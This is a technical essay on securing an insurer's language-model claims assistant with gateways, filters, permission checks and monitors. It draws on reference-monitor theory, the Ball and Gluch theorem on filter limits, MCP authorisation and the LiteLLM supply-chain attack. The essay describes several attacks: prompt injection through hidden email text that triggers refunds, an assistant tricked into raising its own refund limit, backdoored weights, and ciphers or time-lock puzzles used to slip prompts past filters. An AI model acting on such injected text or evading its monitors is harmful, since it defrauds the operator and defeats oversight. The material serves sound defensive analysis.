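| Prevent data leakage | Partly | The operator can keep data out of the prompt, but cannot recognise every form in which the model might repeat what is in it |
| Prevent harmful output | Partly | A filter stops only what it recognises |
| Prevent unauthorised actions | Partly | A permission check stops forbidden actions, but not a permitted action with a bad cause |
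| Contain no hidden backdoor | No | This is a property of the trained weights |
| Give correct output on manipulated input | No | A wrapper can reject a wrong answer but does not have the right one |
| Keep memorised training data secret | No | The data stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy can try to extract it |

The rows on logging and quotas look more lenient than CENELEC's draft, which assigns audit records and protection from floods to the component. For logging, the requirements differ because the draft's audit records cover configuration changes, software updates and account changes as well as access. A gateway cannot record any of those changes if an administrator makes them at the server's own keyboard. The insurer's R2 requires only a log of every call, which a gateway can provide in full.

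The gateway's quotas should limit tokens as well as requests. The draft mentions complicated database queries as one way to overload a component, and a very long prompt has the same effect on a language model. A limit of 100 requests an hour does little if each request contains a whole book.

### What the partial cases leave over

The most effective way to prevent data leakage is to control what enters the prompt. If the claims system looks up the sender of each email and gives the model only that customer's file, the model has no other customer's file to repeat, however the request is worded. This meets most of R3, the requirement to keep one customer's data from anyone else.

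Some leaks remain possible. If an attacker forges the sender's address, the claims system will fetch the victim's file and the assistant may answer questions about it. A file can also contain details of other people, such as the address of the other driver in a collision. A filter on outgoing replies can hold back an address that looks out of place, but it may miss one that the model has translated or split across two sentences. The insurer can reduce this risk by removing third parties' details from the file before the model reads it, although the assistant may need some of them to settle the claim.

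Harmful output is harder to control because much of the harm depends on context. A filter can, with some reliability, catch threats, insults and instructions for making weapons. But suppose the assistant tells a customer that her policy excludes flood damage when it doesn't. The error could cost her thousands of pounds, and nothing in the text reveals it. To catch it, a filter would have to consult the policy and interpret it correctly, which the assistant has just failed to do. The insurer could have a program send pre-approved wording whenever a customer asks about cover. That would prevent many such errors but make the assistant less useful.

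A permission check can enforce firm limits against unauthorised actions. The insurer might allow refunds only to the bank account already on file, only once per claim, and only up to £200. An ordinary program applies these rules, so they hold even if an email manipulates the model. An attacker can't redirect a payment to a new account or empty the refund budget with one message.

The check still allows any refund that follows the rules but should not be paid. A customer who invents a £190 repair gets £190, so R4 remains unmet, but the insurer now knows the most it can lose on one claim.

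### Requirements about the model itself

A wrapper can also reduce the risk in the last three rows of the table. For example, the £200 limit applies to every refund, including one that a backdoor triggers. These rows are still marked "no" because the wrapper doesn't meet any part of the requirement. The insurer can split R4, which covers unauthorised actions, into a part that the permission check guarantees, such as the destination of the money, and a part that it doesn't. It can't split "The model contains no backdoor" in this way.

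A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model during training and set off by a particular trigger, which could be an odd phrase or an ordinary one. A filter could block the trigger if the insurer knew what it was, but then the insurer would also know that the model had a backdoor and would presumably stop using it. The insurer can look for evidence of who trained the model, what data they used, and whether anyone could have altered the file since. This evidence also comes from outside the model, but it only gives the insurer a reason to trust the weights and does not control them.

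Getting correct output from manipulated input is a separate problem. If the assistant also estimated repair costs from photographs, a customer could alter a few pixels so that the model identifies a scratch as a crushed door. A wrapper might flag the unusually high estimate and pass the claim to an employee. This would prevent the overpayment, but the employee would have to produce the correct estimate.

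The insurer could improve reliability by running three different models and using the middle estimate, a form of redundancy engineers also use elsewhere. The combined system might then give the right answer even when one model is wrong. But two of the three models still have to get the altered photograph right, so the requirement now applies to the group instead of a single model. Models trained on similar data may also fail on the same photograph.

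Memorised training data is the most debatable of the three. If the weights never leave the insurer's machines, quotas and filters make extraction slower and less likely to succeed, and one could argue for "partly". The argument fails once someone copies the weights, because the copy has no gateway in front of it. The developer of the insurer's open-weight model has already published the weights, so anyone can get at what the model memorised in its original training. If the insurer fine-tunes the model on past claims, the new weights may contain customers' names and injuries, and the insurer will have to guard them as carefully as the claims themselves. Leaving customers' details out of the training data would be safer.

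### Standards and laws written for AI

NIST is preparing overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. The project was formerly called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), and older documents still use that name. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project changed its name to COSIS in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

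The project is behind its original schedule. In an annotated outline issued in January, NIST (2026) planned to publish two volumes for public comment by the end of June, but in late October the outline was still the newest document on the project page. The first two volumes cover the method and predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts equipment failures. The insurer's assistant would come under the later volumes on generative AI and agents. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027.

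The outline allows for measures outside the AI component. NIST assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline of ordinary controls, and that some basic controls sit in the IT system underneath the AI. Access control for the AI may be part of the organisation's general identity system. This agrees with the "fully" rows of the table. The candidate controls also include input validation, output filtering and measures against data theft, which correspond to the "partly" rows. Another candidate control covers provenance, which is relevant to backdoors.

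One possible control is to restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. In NIST's example of a system that ranks job applicants, the employer can require a certain file format but cannot limit CVs to people it already trusts. The insurer has the same problem with its customers' emails.

The outline's assumptions and list of controls don't include a test of whether an outside measure protects as well as a built-in one. NIST creates its overlays by tailoring the baselines, so its existing rules on compensating controls presumably still apply. An agency would then have to explain how an output filter, for example, satisfies the requirement it replaces.

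The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, has a provision that closely fits the insurer's position. A developer or operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must assess the risk, have mitigating controls and be able to justify the choice. The standard therefore accepts outside measures for weak components, but it doesn't specify how much protection they must give. An operator could satisfy the provision with a control much weaker than the missing one if its risk assessment supported the decision.

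Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality, which largely match the "no" rows. The duty applies to the whole system, which can include its wrappers, and the article also accepts redundancy and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It does not mention equivalence, but requires technical solutions to suit the circumstances and the risks. A provider that cannot show its model is free of backdoors could therefore argue that limiting the damage from one is enough. An assistant for small claims probably falls outside the Act's high-risk category, which for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies.

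A product covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, if its declaration of conformity shows that it achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires. This condition matters to a supplier using the amended Part 4-2, because the component requirements in CENELEC's draft contain nothing specific to trained models, so a controller could meet all of them and still run a model with a backdoor.

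In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology that relies heavily on measures outside the model. It advises operators to keep a person involved in important decisions, make sure the plant can continue safely when the AI fails, and preferably send data out to the AI without giving it a way back into the control network. The guidance sets no test of equivalence for any of these measures. It also advises that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such plants.

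## What a wrapper can and cannot enforce

The insurer's gateway can identify every caller only if nothing reaches the server by another route. Computer scientists worked on the same problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a program, a file or a device against a list of what each user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

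- Always invoked: no access avoids the check.
- Tamper-proof: the programs under its control cannot alter it.
- Small enough to verify: people can analyse and test it completely.

### What breaks when a condition fails

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the first condition complete mediation, which requires checking authority on every access to every object. This is stricter than checking only when a session opens. If the gateway checks an employee's key on Monday and keeps the session open all week, the employee could be dismissed on Tuesday and still read customers' files on Friday.

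The nightly batch job that connects straight to the server also breaks this condition. Anderson allows programs to skip the check but counts them as part of the security mechanism, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The insurer could exempt the batch job, but would then have to examine it as carefully as the gateway.

Tampering can defeat a check that works correctly. Suppose the assistant has a tool for editing files, and the gateway keeps its refund limit in a file on the same machine. A hostile email could get the assistant to raise the limit from £200 to £20,000 and then request a refund. The gateway would let the request through because it was within the new limit. The insurer therefore has to keep the gateway's rules where the assistant has no write access.

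Without the third condition, nobody can know whether the other two hold. Test attacks can't show that they do, because, as Anderson points out, the security of a system is still unknown when hired attackers find no way in. A reviewer can read a permission check of 200 lines in an afternoon and work out what it does in every case. Nobody can do this for a filter built on a language model with billions of parameters, so such a filter fails the third condition however well it scores in tests.

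Anderson's example of a commercial system that failed all three requirements is the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while most of the operating system was running, including when the operating system read a file for a program. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and testers had broken into it several times.

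Anderson wrote that a system not designed for security has "little chance" of becoming secure by retrofit, which is a serious objection to wrappers. But he made an exception for a system whose users can only submit queries, as long as a monitor checks every reference to the database and the system's builders are trustworthy. Users who can write and run their own programs have far more ways to attack a machine.

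The claims assistant is close to the exception as long as its tools can only look up files and request refunds. An agent that writes and runs code on the insurer's machines is close to the general case and could fairly easily bypass a check on its refund tool alone.

### Wrappers around commercial software

By the late 1990s the US Defense Department relied heavily on commercial software it had not designed. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DOD security software* reported that DARPA, the department's research agency, was developing wrappers to "compensate for the possible shortcomings" of such products.

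The closest precedent for today's AI wrappers is *Hardening COTS software with generic software wrappers* (Fraser, Badger and Feldman, 1999), which described a way to add security to commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products without changing their source code. The wrappers intercepted system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, use the network or start another program. They ran inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the paper described them as non-bypassable. Developers wrote the wrappers in a special language meant to make them easier to reuse, and the team built prototypes for the Solaris and FreeBSD operating systems.

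One drawback of this design is that code in the kernel has full control of the machine, so a bug in the wrapper could do more damage than a bug in the product. The wrapper also adds running time, depending on how often it has to act. Schneider (2000) notes in *Enforceable Security Policies* that checking every machine instruction could be quite slow. Checking system calls adds much less time, because the program hands control to the operating system at that moment anyway. A language model may take several seconds to answer, so users won't notice a permission check that takes a few milliseconds.

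The term "non-bypassable" was too strong for system call wrappers. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* examined three such systems, including the toolkit for generic software wrappers, and found ways to gain extra privileges and avoid the audit log. The attacks work because a computer does several things at once. For example, a program asks to open a harmless file, waits until the wrapper has approved the name, and swaps in another name before the kernel reads it. The kernel then opens a file the wrapper never approved, even though the wrapper checked the call.

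The insurer could make the same mistake with its approval step. Suppose an employee approves a £90 refund, but the payment tool reads the amount from a draft that the assistant can still edit. The assistant could then change the amount to £900 before the tool reads it. To prevent this, the insurer should store the approved amount and account where the assistant cannot change them, and make the payment tool use only that copy.

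A wrapper can also protect another protective layer. *Using Operating System Wrappers to Increase the Resiliency of Commercial Firewalls* (Epstein, Thomas and Monteith, 2000) describes putting wrappers around the proxies inside several firewalls so that a bug in a proxy could not defeat the firewall. The insurer could similarly restrict its gateway program, for instance by preventing it from starting other programs or opening files it doesn't need.

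### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. Schneider analysed mechanisms that monitor a running system's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These mechanisms include reference monitors and firewalls, and a gateway that checks tool calls works in much the same way.

Treat each run of the claims assistant as a sequence of events $\sigma$: an email arrives, the assistant opens a file, an employee approves a claim, the assistant requests a refund. Let $\Psi$ be the set of all possible sequences and $\Gamma$ the set of those that obey the rule. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce the rule only if it is a safety property, which means that for every $\sigma$ in $\Psi$:

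$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \tau \in \Psi:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

Here $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ events of the run and $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, every run that breaks the rule reaches a point, after finitely many events, where no later events can undo the violation. The monitor has to act by then, and it can use only the events so far, not future events or what would have happened in a different run.

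"No refund without approval" is a safety property because once a run includes an unapproved refund, no later event can undo the violation. The monitor needs only a list of approved claims. It adds a claim when an employee approves it, removes the claim when the refund goes out, and blocks refunds for claims not on the list.

The rule covers only the events that its writer has defined. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. Whoever writes the rule must identify every way to send a message, and some may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. The insurer would likewise have to find every way the assistant can give a customer money. The assistant might be able to issue a voucher, reduce next year's premium, or email a colleague in accounts to ask for a payment.

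Safety properties can be enforced together. If one monitor enforces the £200 limit and another enforces approval, every refund has to satisfy both. Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any looser version of it, although the strictest possible rule allows no refunds at all.

Other rules that the insurer might want give mixed results:

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most one refund per claim | Yes | The monitor can refuse the second refund |
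| Every valid claim is paid eventually | No | However long the customer has waited, the payment could still come |
| Every customer gets a reply within 24 hours | No | The monitor can detect a missed deadline but cannot stop the clock |
| No reply reveals anything about another customer | No, but it can enforce a stricter rule | A leak shows only when one compares several runs |
| The model was not misled | No | A misled model and a sound one can produce the same events |

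A wrapper can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but that is not enough. The 24-hour rule is a safety property, since a missed deadline stays missed, yet a wrapper cannot enforce it. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

A filter that checks a chatbot's whole answer before the customer sees any of it can prevent harm from that answer. If the chatbot displays its answer word by word and the filter runs as the words appear, the filter can cut off the rest of the answer but cannot take back what the customer has already read.

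### Leaks and misled models

A rule against leaking information is an information-flow policy, which is Schneider's main example of a policy that no such monitor can enforce exactly. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that several homes in her street have flooded. It may have taken this from a news report or from her neighbour's claim. A monitor cannot tell which source it used, because it has access to only one run. To find out, the insurer would have to change the neighbour's file, run the assistant again and see whether the reply changed.

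A wrapper can prevent an insurer's AI assistant from leaking other customers' information by enforcing a rule stricter than a ban on leaks, such as keeping those customers' files out of the prompt. The stricter rule also blocks some harmless work. When two of the insurer's own customers crash into each other, for example, the assistant may need both files to settle the claim.

It is even harder to enforce the rule that the model must not be misled. Suppose that in one run, the assistant reads an invoice for a customer's real burst pipe and requests a £90 refund. In another, hidden text in an email persuades it to request £90 for a repair that never took place. If the monitor records an email, a file lookup and a refund request in both runs, any rule about those events has to treat the runs alike. A wrapper could also read the emails, which do differ, but it would then have to judge how the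 text affected the model, and it can't determine that from the text alone.

R4, the requirement that no outside text may cause a refund, has the same problem. A line of text caused a refund if the assistant would not have requested the refund without it, so checking R4 also means comparing two runs. The insurer could make that comparison by deleting a suspicious line and running the assistant again. This goes beyond what Schneider's monitors do, and it might catch some attacks. However, it requires a second run, and somebody or something has to pick the right line to delete.

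No wrapper can observe whether a refund is justified. An approval step lets the wrapper guarantee instead that an employee approved each refund, although the employee may have been wrong to approve it.

### When the monitor can also edit

Schneider's monitors can only stop a system. He thought substituting an acceptable step for a forbidden one would make no material difference. Later researchers proved that monitors that can insert events and hold events back can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

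For example, the insurer may want each refund to come with an entry in its accounts, so that either both happen or neither does. A monitor that can only stop the assistant has to let one of them happen first. If the assistant crashes between the two, the accounts are wrong. A monitor that can edit the assistant's actions holds the refund until the assistant has submitted the entry, and then releases both.

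Editing is useful in practice because the wrapper can replace a forbidden refund with a referral to an employee, so the customer still gets an answer. But the wrapper still has only the events it observes, so editing doesn't help it tell whether the model was misled.

### Can a filter recognise every harmful prompt?

Filters instead judge the content itself. A theorem about their limits is narrower than the claim in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which presented it as a new mathematical argument showing that language models with filters "can never be completely safe".

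Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. Its developers may train it by trying prompts on the model, but in use it has no access to the model's weights. It also has to let ordinary prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything. Informally, their main theorem is:

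For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful output and that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones.

"Much faster" means that if the model takes $t$ steps, the filter takes fewer than about $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half, for example, and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to well under a thousand.

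The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle lets someone lock a message quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computation. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Cryptographers have candidates, the best known from 1996, but they have not proved that no shortcut exists. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, also assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

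A weaker filter cannot work for every model, because an attacker can hide a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The filter can't reject all prompts that contain a puzzle, because in its limited time it cannot tell them from ordinary prompts.

*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, gives two practical reasons why the filter has to be weaker than the model. An operator who had a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter in the model's place. If the filter were equally capable but not trustworthy, the operator would need another filter to check it. According to Ball and colleagues, Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models, and a much bigger filter would also be slow and expensive.

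The 2025 paper also considers a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, no filter with a practical running time can detect the harmful prompts, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. These results need weaker cryptographic assumptions than the main theorem, but they assume a more malicious model.

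A filter on the model's answers has more information, because it receives both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues nevertheless prove a similar result for this kind of filter, which holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem concerns harm that only becomes apparent later, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a firm away from certain clients. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

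### Worst cases and ordinary models

The main theorem shows that some models defeat every fast filter, but not that all models do. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out in their notes that the malicious model in the proof is a new one built around an ordinary model, and that the theorem does not show that an attacker can break any particular model already in use. In the 2025 paper, Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way.

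One of the two answers to this is that an outside body may impose a filter without access to the models' internals. Such a filter should work for all models, so a single counterexample is enough to show that it fails. This argument is convincing against a vendor who promises a filter that makes any model safe, but much less so against the insurer, which needs a filter for one model.

Their other answer is that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million from a smart contract on the Ethereum network through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity. The theft is a reason for caution, but it is little evidence of how often filters fail in practice, which has to be measured. The 2026 version adds small experiments in which simple ciphers usually helped harmful prompts get past two existing filters, so the general idea of hiding instructions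 behind extra work carries over to ordinary models.

The insurer should take the theorem more seriously if it doesn't know who trained its model. It then can't rule out a hidden mode like the one in the proof, and no fast filter is guaranteed to catch the prompts that trigger that mode.

Ball and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly that filtering for safety requires about as much computing as the model itself, plus access to its internals. The theorem supports only part of this conclusion. It rules out a filter that works for every model while using much less computing than the model and having no access to its internals, but it doesn't show that a filter with more computing and such access would succeed.

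It also applies only to layers that have to recognise harmful content, so it does not weaken the £200 limit on refunds.

The theorem assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to hide an instruction in, so the insurer could also limit that variation. A web form on which customers choose the type of damage from a list and enter an amount would leave very little room for a hidden instruction. But customers could then no longer explain in their own words what had happened, and the insurer would hardly need a language model to read the form.

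## Gateways and proxies for access, identity and logging

A gateway can meet R1 (identify every caller) and R2 (log every call) with fixed rules, because neither requirement depends on what a prompt means. Suppose the insurer puts a gateway in front of its model server, and a claims handler asks the assistant to summarise a file about a burst pipe.

### One request, step by step

The claims system sends the handler's request to the gateway, which deals with it in seven steps:

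1. It ends the encrypted connection and decrypts the request, because it can't check what it can't read.
2. It authenticates the caller. The request carries a token, a short signed text in which the insurer's login service names the handler and sets an expiry time. The gateway checks the signature and the time.
3. It checks permission. The handler may ask for summaries, but only two administrators may load or delete models.
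4. It applies the quota by counting the tokens (here, word fragments) in the prompt and refusing the request if the handler has used up the day's allowance.
5. It swaps the credential. It removes the handler's token and adds whatever the component behind it accepts, which for a commercial model would be the insurer's secret key. The insurer's own server accepts no credentials, so there the gateway only removes the token.
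6. It forwards the request, encrypting it again if other machines could read the traffic.
7. It logs the time, the handler, the claim number and the outcome, and returns the answer.

Many operators also run content filters at this point.

The gateway should write a log entry before it forwards a request and add the outcome later. If it writes the entry only after the answer arrives, and crashes while the model is working, the call leaves no record. Writing the entry first also makes R2 a rule that a monitor can enforce, because the gateway can refuse to forward any request it has not recorded. The gateway should log refused requests too, since an investigator will want to know about repeated attempts to use a former employee's token.

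The gateway can meet R1 and R2 fully because both are deterministic rules about facts available to it, namely whether a signature is valid and whether a request arrived. A hostile email may mislead the model, but it cannot make a false signature valid, and the gateway checks signatures without input from the model. A thief with the handler's unlocked laptop would still get through, as with a built-in login.

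Some calls aren't started by an employee, such as those made when the assistant reads an email that arrives overnight or when the nightly batch job runs. A customer who sends an email hasn't logged in, so the gateway can identify only the program that submits the request. Each program therefore needs its own identity, and the log entry should include a reference to the email so that an investigator can trace a refund back to it.

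The insurer also has to decide how much of each call to keep. The full text would let an investigator find the hidden line that led to a wrong refund, but it would also turn the log into a second copy of customers' medical and financial details. A log with only names, times and sizes is safer and still satisfies R2 as written. One compromise is to delete the full text after a few months and keep the rest for longer.

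### A gateway in front of tools

The assistant also calls tools, increasingly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, such as `look_up_claim` or `issue_refund`, and an MCP client inside the assistant calls them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, donated the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in 2025, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits.

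The current authorisation rules date from 28 July 2026, and they are optional. A tool server that accepts calls from anybody can comply with the protocol, in which case it has the same gap as the insurer's model server. For servers that do support authorisation over the network, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving a program limited access without giving it the user's password:

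1. The client calls the refund server without a token. The server refuses with status code 401 and tells the client where to find the details of its authorisation server, the service that issues tokens.
2. The client opens a browser, where the handler logs in and approves the access. The client has to name the tool server for which it wants the token.
3. The authorisation server issues the token.
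4. The client attaches the token to every request. The refund server checks that the token is valid and was issued for this particular server. An expired token gets another 401, and a valid token without the necessary permission gets a 403.

The tool server never issues tokens. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, the authorisation server establishes who the caller is and what access they have, but the tool server still validates the token and applies its own policy.

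A gateway can sit between the client and several tool servers, acting as a server to the client and as a client to the tool servers. A refund request goes through the same seven steps as a request to the model, except that the permission check can apply to individual tools. A trainee might be allowed to call `look_up_claim` but not `issue_refund`. The sample call in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* has the tool's name in a header, which comes before the main content of the request, so a gateway can find the name without reading the rest. The gateway or the tool server must also compare the header with the content, because a caller could otherwise label a refund as a lookup.

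The rules require the credential swap because a server may not accept or pass on a token issued for another server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls forwarding such a token "token passthrough" and explains the danger. If the gateway forwarded the handler's own token to the payment server, the payment server would have to accept tokens meant for the gateway. Anyone with such a token could then call the payment server directly and avoid the gateway's quotas and log. Tying a token to one server works only if the authorisation server supports it (Model Context Protocol, 2026, security considerations), so the insurer should check this before relying on it.

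The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Nwodo and Garg (2026) warn that teams can no longer rely on an earlier connection to carry context such as identity or permissions. This inconveniences existing systems but helps complete mediation, because a gateway now has to check each request separately. Even with these checks, a dismissed employee's token works until it expires, unless the gateway also consults a list of cancelled tokens.

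A server that needs to remember something between requests now issues a reference, such as a number for a half-finished claim. Under the protocol's guidance, servers must not accept this reference as proof of identity. Otherwise, anyone who guessed the number could continue somebody else's claim.

A network gateway misses calls to tool servers that run on the same machine as the assistant. MCP allows the two programs to exchange messages directly, and its authorisation rules are not meant for that case. The local tool server instead takes its credentials from its environment, for instance from a setting on the machine. For R2 to cover these tools, the insurer has to move them behind the gateway or make them keep their own logs.

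### When callers can still reach the server directly

A gateway fails to meet R1 and R2 if callers can go around it, usually because of a simple configuration mistake. Ollama accepts only local connections by default, but *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its official Docker image listens on every network address when run with the standard instructions. An operator could add a gateway on one port and leave the server open on another.

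Xu and colleagues measured how often Ollama servers are exposed to the internet by trying Ollama's standard port on every IPv4 address daily from February 2025 to February 2026. They counted only addresses that returned a valid Ollama response, then queried each one for its Ollama version and list of models.

For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for the ports, page titles and headers typical of 15 programs, and checked a sample of the results by hand. They found 320,102 services, nearly half of them Ollama. The total includes chat interfaces and programming notebooks, some of which may well require a login.

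The Ollama counts differ widely:

| Study | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses responding on one day | 10,473 on the first day, 16,059 on the last |
| Xu and colleagues | Different addresses over the whole year | 152,137 |
| Hou and colleagues | Entries in a search index on 20 April 2025 | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Different hosts over 293 days | 175,108 |

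The figure Hou and colleagues took from FOFA is more than nine times the highest daily count in the year-long scan, which was 16,821, recorded five days later. FOFA's index probably kept many servers that had already disappeared, although the search may also have matched more loosely. The daily scans are the better guide to how many servers are exposed at any one time. The larger totals still matter to an operator who opens a port for just an afternoon, since 26.4% of the addresses in the year-long scan appeared on only one day and the scanner still found them.

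One check by Xu and colleagues gives a hint of how common bypassed gateways are, though none of these studies set out to count them. They tried once to open an encrypted connection to each address on port 443, the standard port for secure websites, and 21,963 attempts succeeded. About 13% of those addresses presented a certificate from Traefik, a program that often serves as a gateway. So roughly 2,900 addresses had a likely proxy on one port and, at some time during the year, an open Ollama server on another. The proxies may have been protecting something else, and some addresses may have changed hands before the check.

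Anyone who reaches an open Ollama server can use its hardware at the operator's expense and delete its models. These servers are often out of date. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses running versions with five known vulnerabilities, and at most 2.9% of them had upgraded by the end of the study.

The remedy is network isolation. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends letting the server accept connections only from its own machine where possible, and putting remote access behind a proxy that requires a login or a VPN (an encrypted private connection). If the gateway runs on a different machine, a firewall has to restrict the server to connections from that machine. The insurer should then test the server's port from both the internet and an ordinary office computer, because a rule that blocks outside connections may still allow them from every computer in the building.

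Isolation costs little in equipment but adds work. Developers lose the direct connection they use to debug, and somebody has to rewrite the batch job to go through the gateway. Each new program that needs the model must have an identity and a firewall rule before it can start.

### When the component sees one shared account

After the credential swap, the component behind the gateway may receive every request under the same account. This does little harm at the model server, because it never distinguished between users, but it can do more harm at the payment system. Suppose the payment system lets trainees refund up to £50 and managers up to £5,000. If every request arrives from a "gateway" account with a manager's rights, a trainee can issue a manager's refund unless the gateway repeats all the payment system's rules.

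The gateway's log still identifies the trainee, so R1 and R2 hold at the gateway. The payment system's log identifies the requester only as "gateway", so an investigator has to match the two logs by time and amount. The insurer can make this easier by giving each request a reference number that both systems record. The number helps trace a refund afterwards, but it doesn't restore the trainee's £50 limit.

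The gateway has to pass on the handler's identity so that the payment system can apply its usual limits. The simplest way is a header with the handler's name, but anyone who can reach the payment system directly could write the same header. A safer method is a new signed token, issued for the payment system, that names both the handler and the gateway acting for her. The payment system can then check the signature before applying the limits. This matters more when requests cross several systems or organisations, because any one of them could drop the name. Requests in MCP deployments may cross several, according to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026).

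Shared accounts can also turn a gateway into a confused deputy, the problem to which David C compared prompt injection. The protocol's security guidance describes an attack on an MCP proxy that uses a single client identity with an outside service:

1. A handler logs in through the proxy and approves its access to the service. The service stores a cookie in her browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy and sends the handler a link.
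3. When she clicks it, the service finds the cookie, assumes that she has already approved the request and skips the approval screen.
4. The proxy sends the resulting login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access in the handler's name.

The attack works because the service cannot tell clients behind the proxy apart. The guidance requires the proxy to ask for approval for each client separately before contacting the service, and to send codes only to the exact address the client registered. The handler therefore sees one more screen, which she may click through without reading.

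Passing identity on can take a lot of work, because every system behind the gateway has to be able to process the tokens. An old payment system may not be able to, in which case the insurer would have to copy that system's limits into the gateway and keep the two sets consistent. For MCP servers, an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets an organisation grant access centrally through its own login service, so employees don't have to approve every tool separately. But this makes the login service even more important, because anyone who can change its settings can grant access to everything.

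### When the gateway itself is compromised

A gateway concentrates risk because it holds the credentials for everything behind it. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two tampered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to language models from many companies, on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the upload of the first, version 1.82.7, to 10:39 UTC. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after.

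Both versions contained hidden code in the gateway program. The code appears to have searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own but belonged to somebody else. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the theft could happen even if nobody started the gateway.

LiteLLM suspects that the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. The attacker apparently used stolen credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so customers could not have found the attack by reading that code. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a running log by the group that first reported the attack to PyPI, adds that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion.

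LiteLLM estimates that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but it says anyone who installed or upgraded its software from PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day may be affected. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, states that PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00. Operators checking their records should use the longer period.

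Customers who ran the official Docker image were unaffected, because LiteLLM pins the packages in that image to exact versions. Anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier was also unaffected. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on the machine. On 30 March it released a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt publishing system. Its notice doesn't include an estimate of how many customers lost credentials.

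Pinning would have protected the insurer on 24 March, but it also delays security fixes until somebody reviews and installs them. A firewall rule that lets the gateway connect only to known addresses would probably have stopped the stolen secrets from leaving, though somebody has to update it whenever the insurer adds a model provider.

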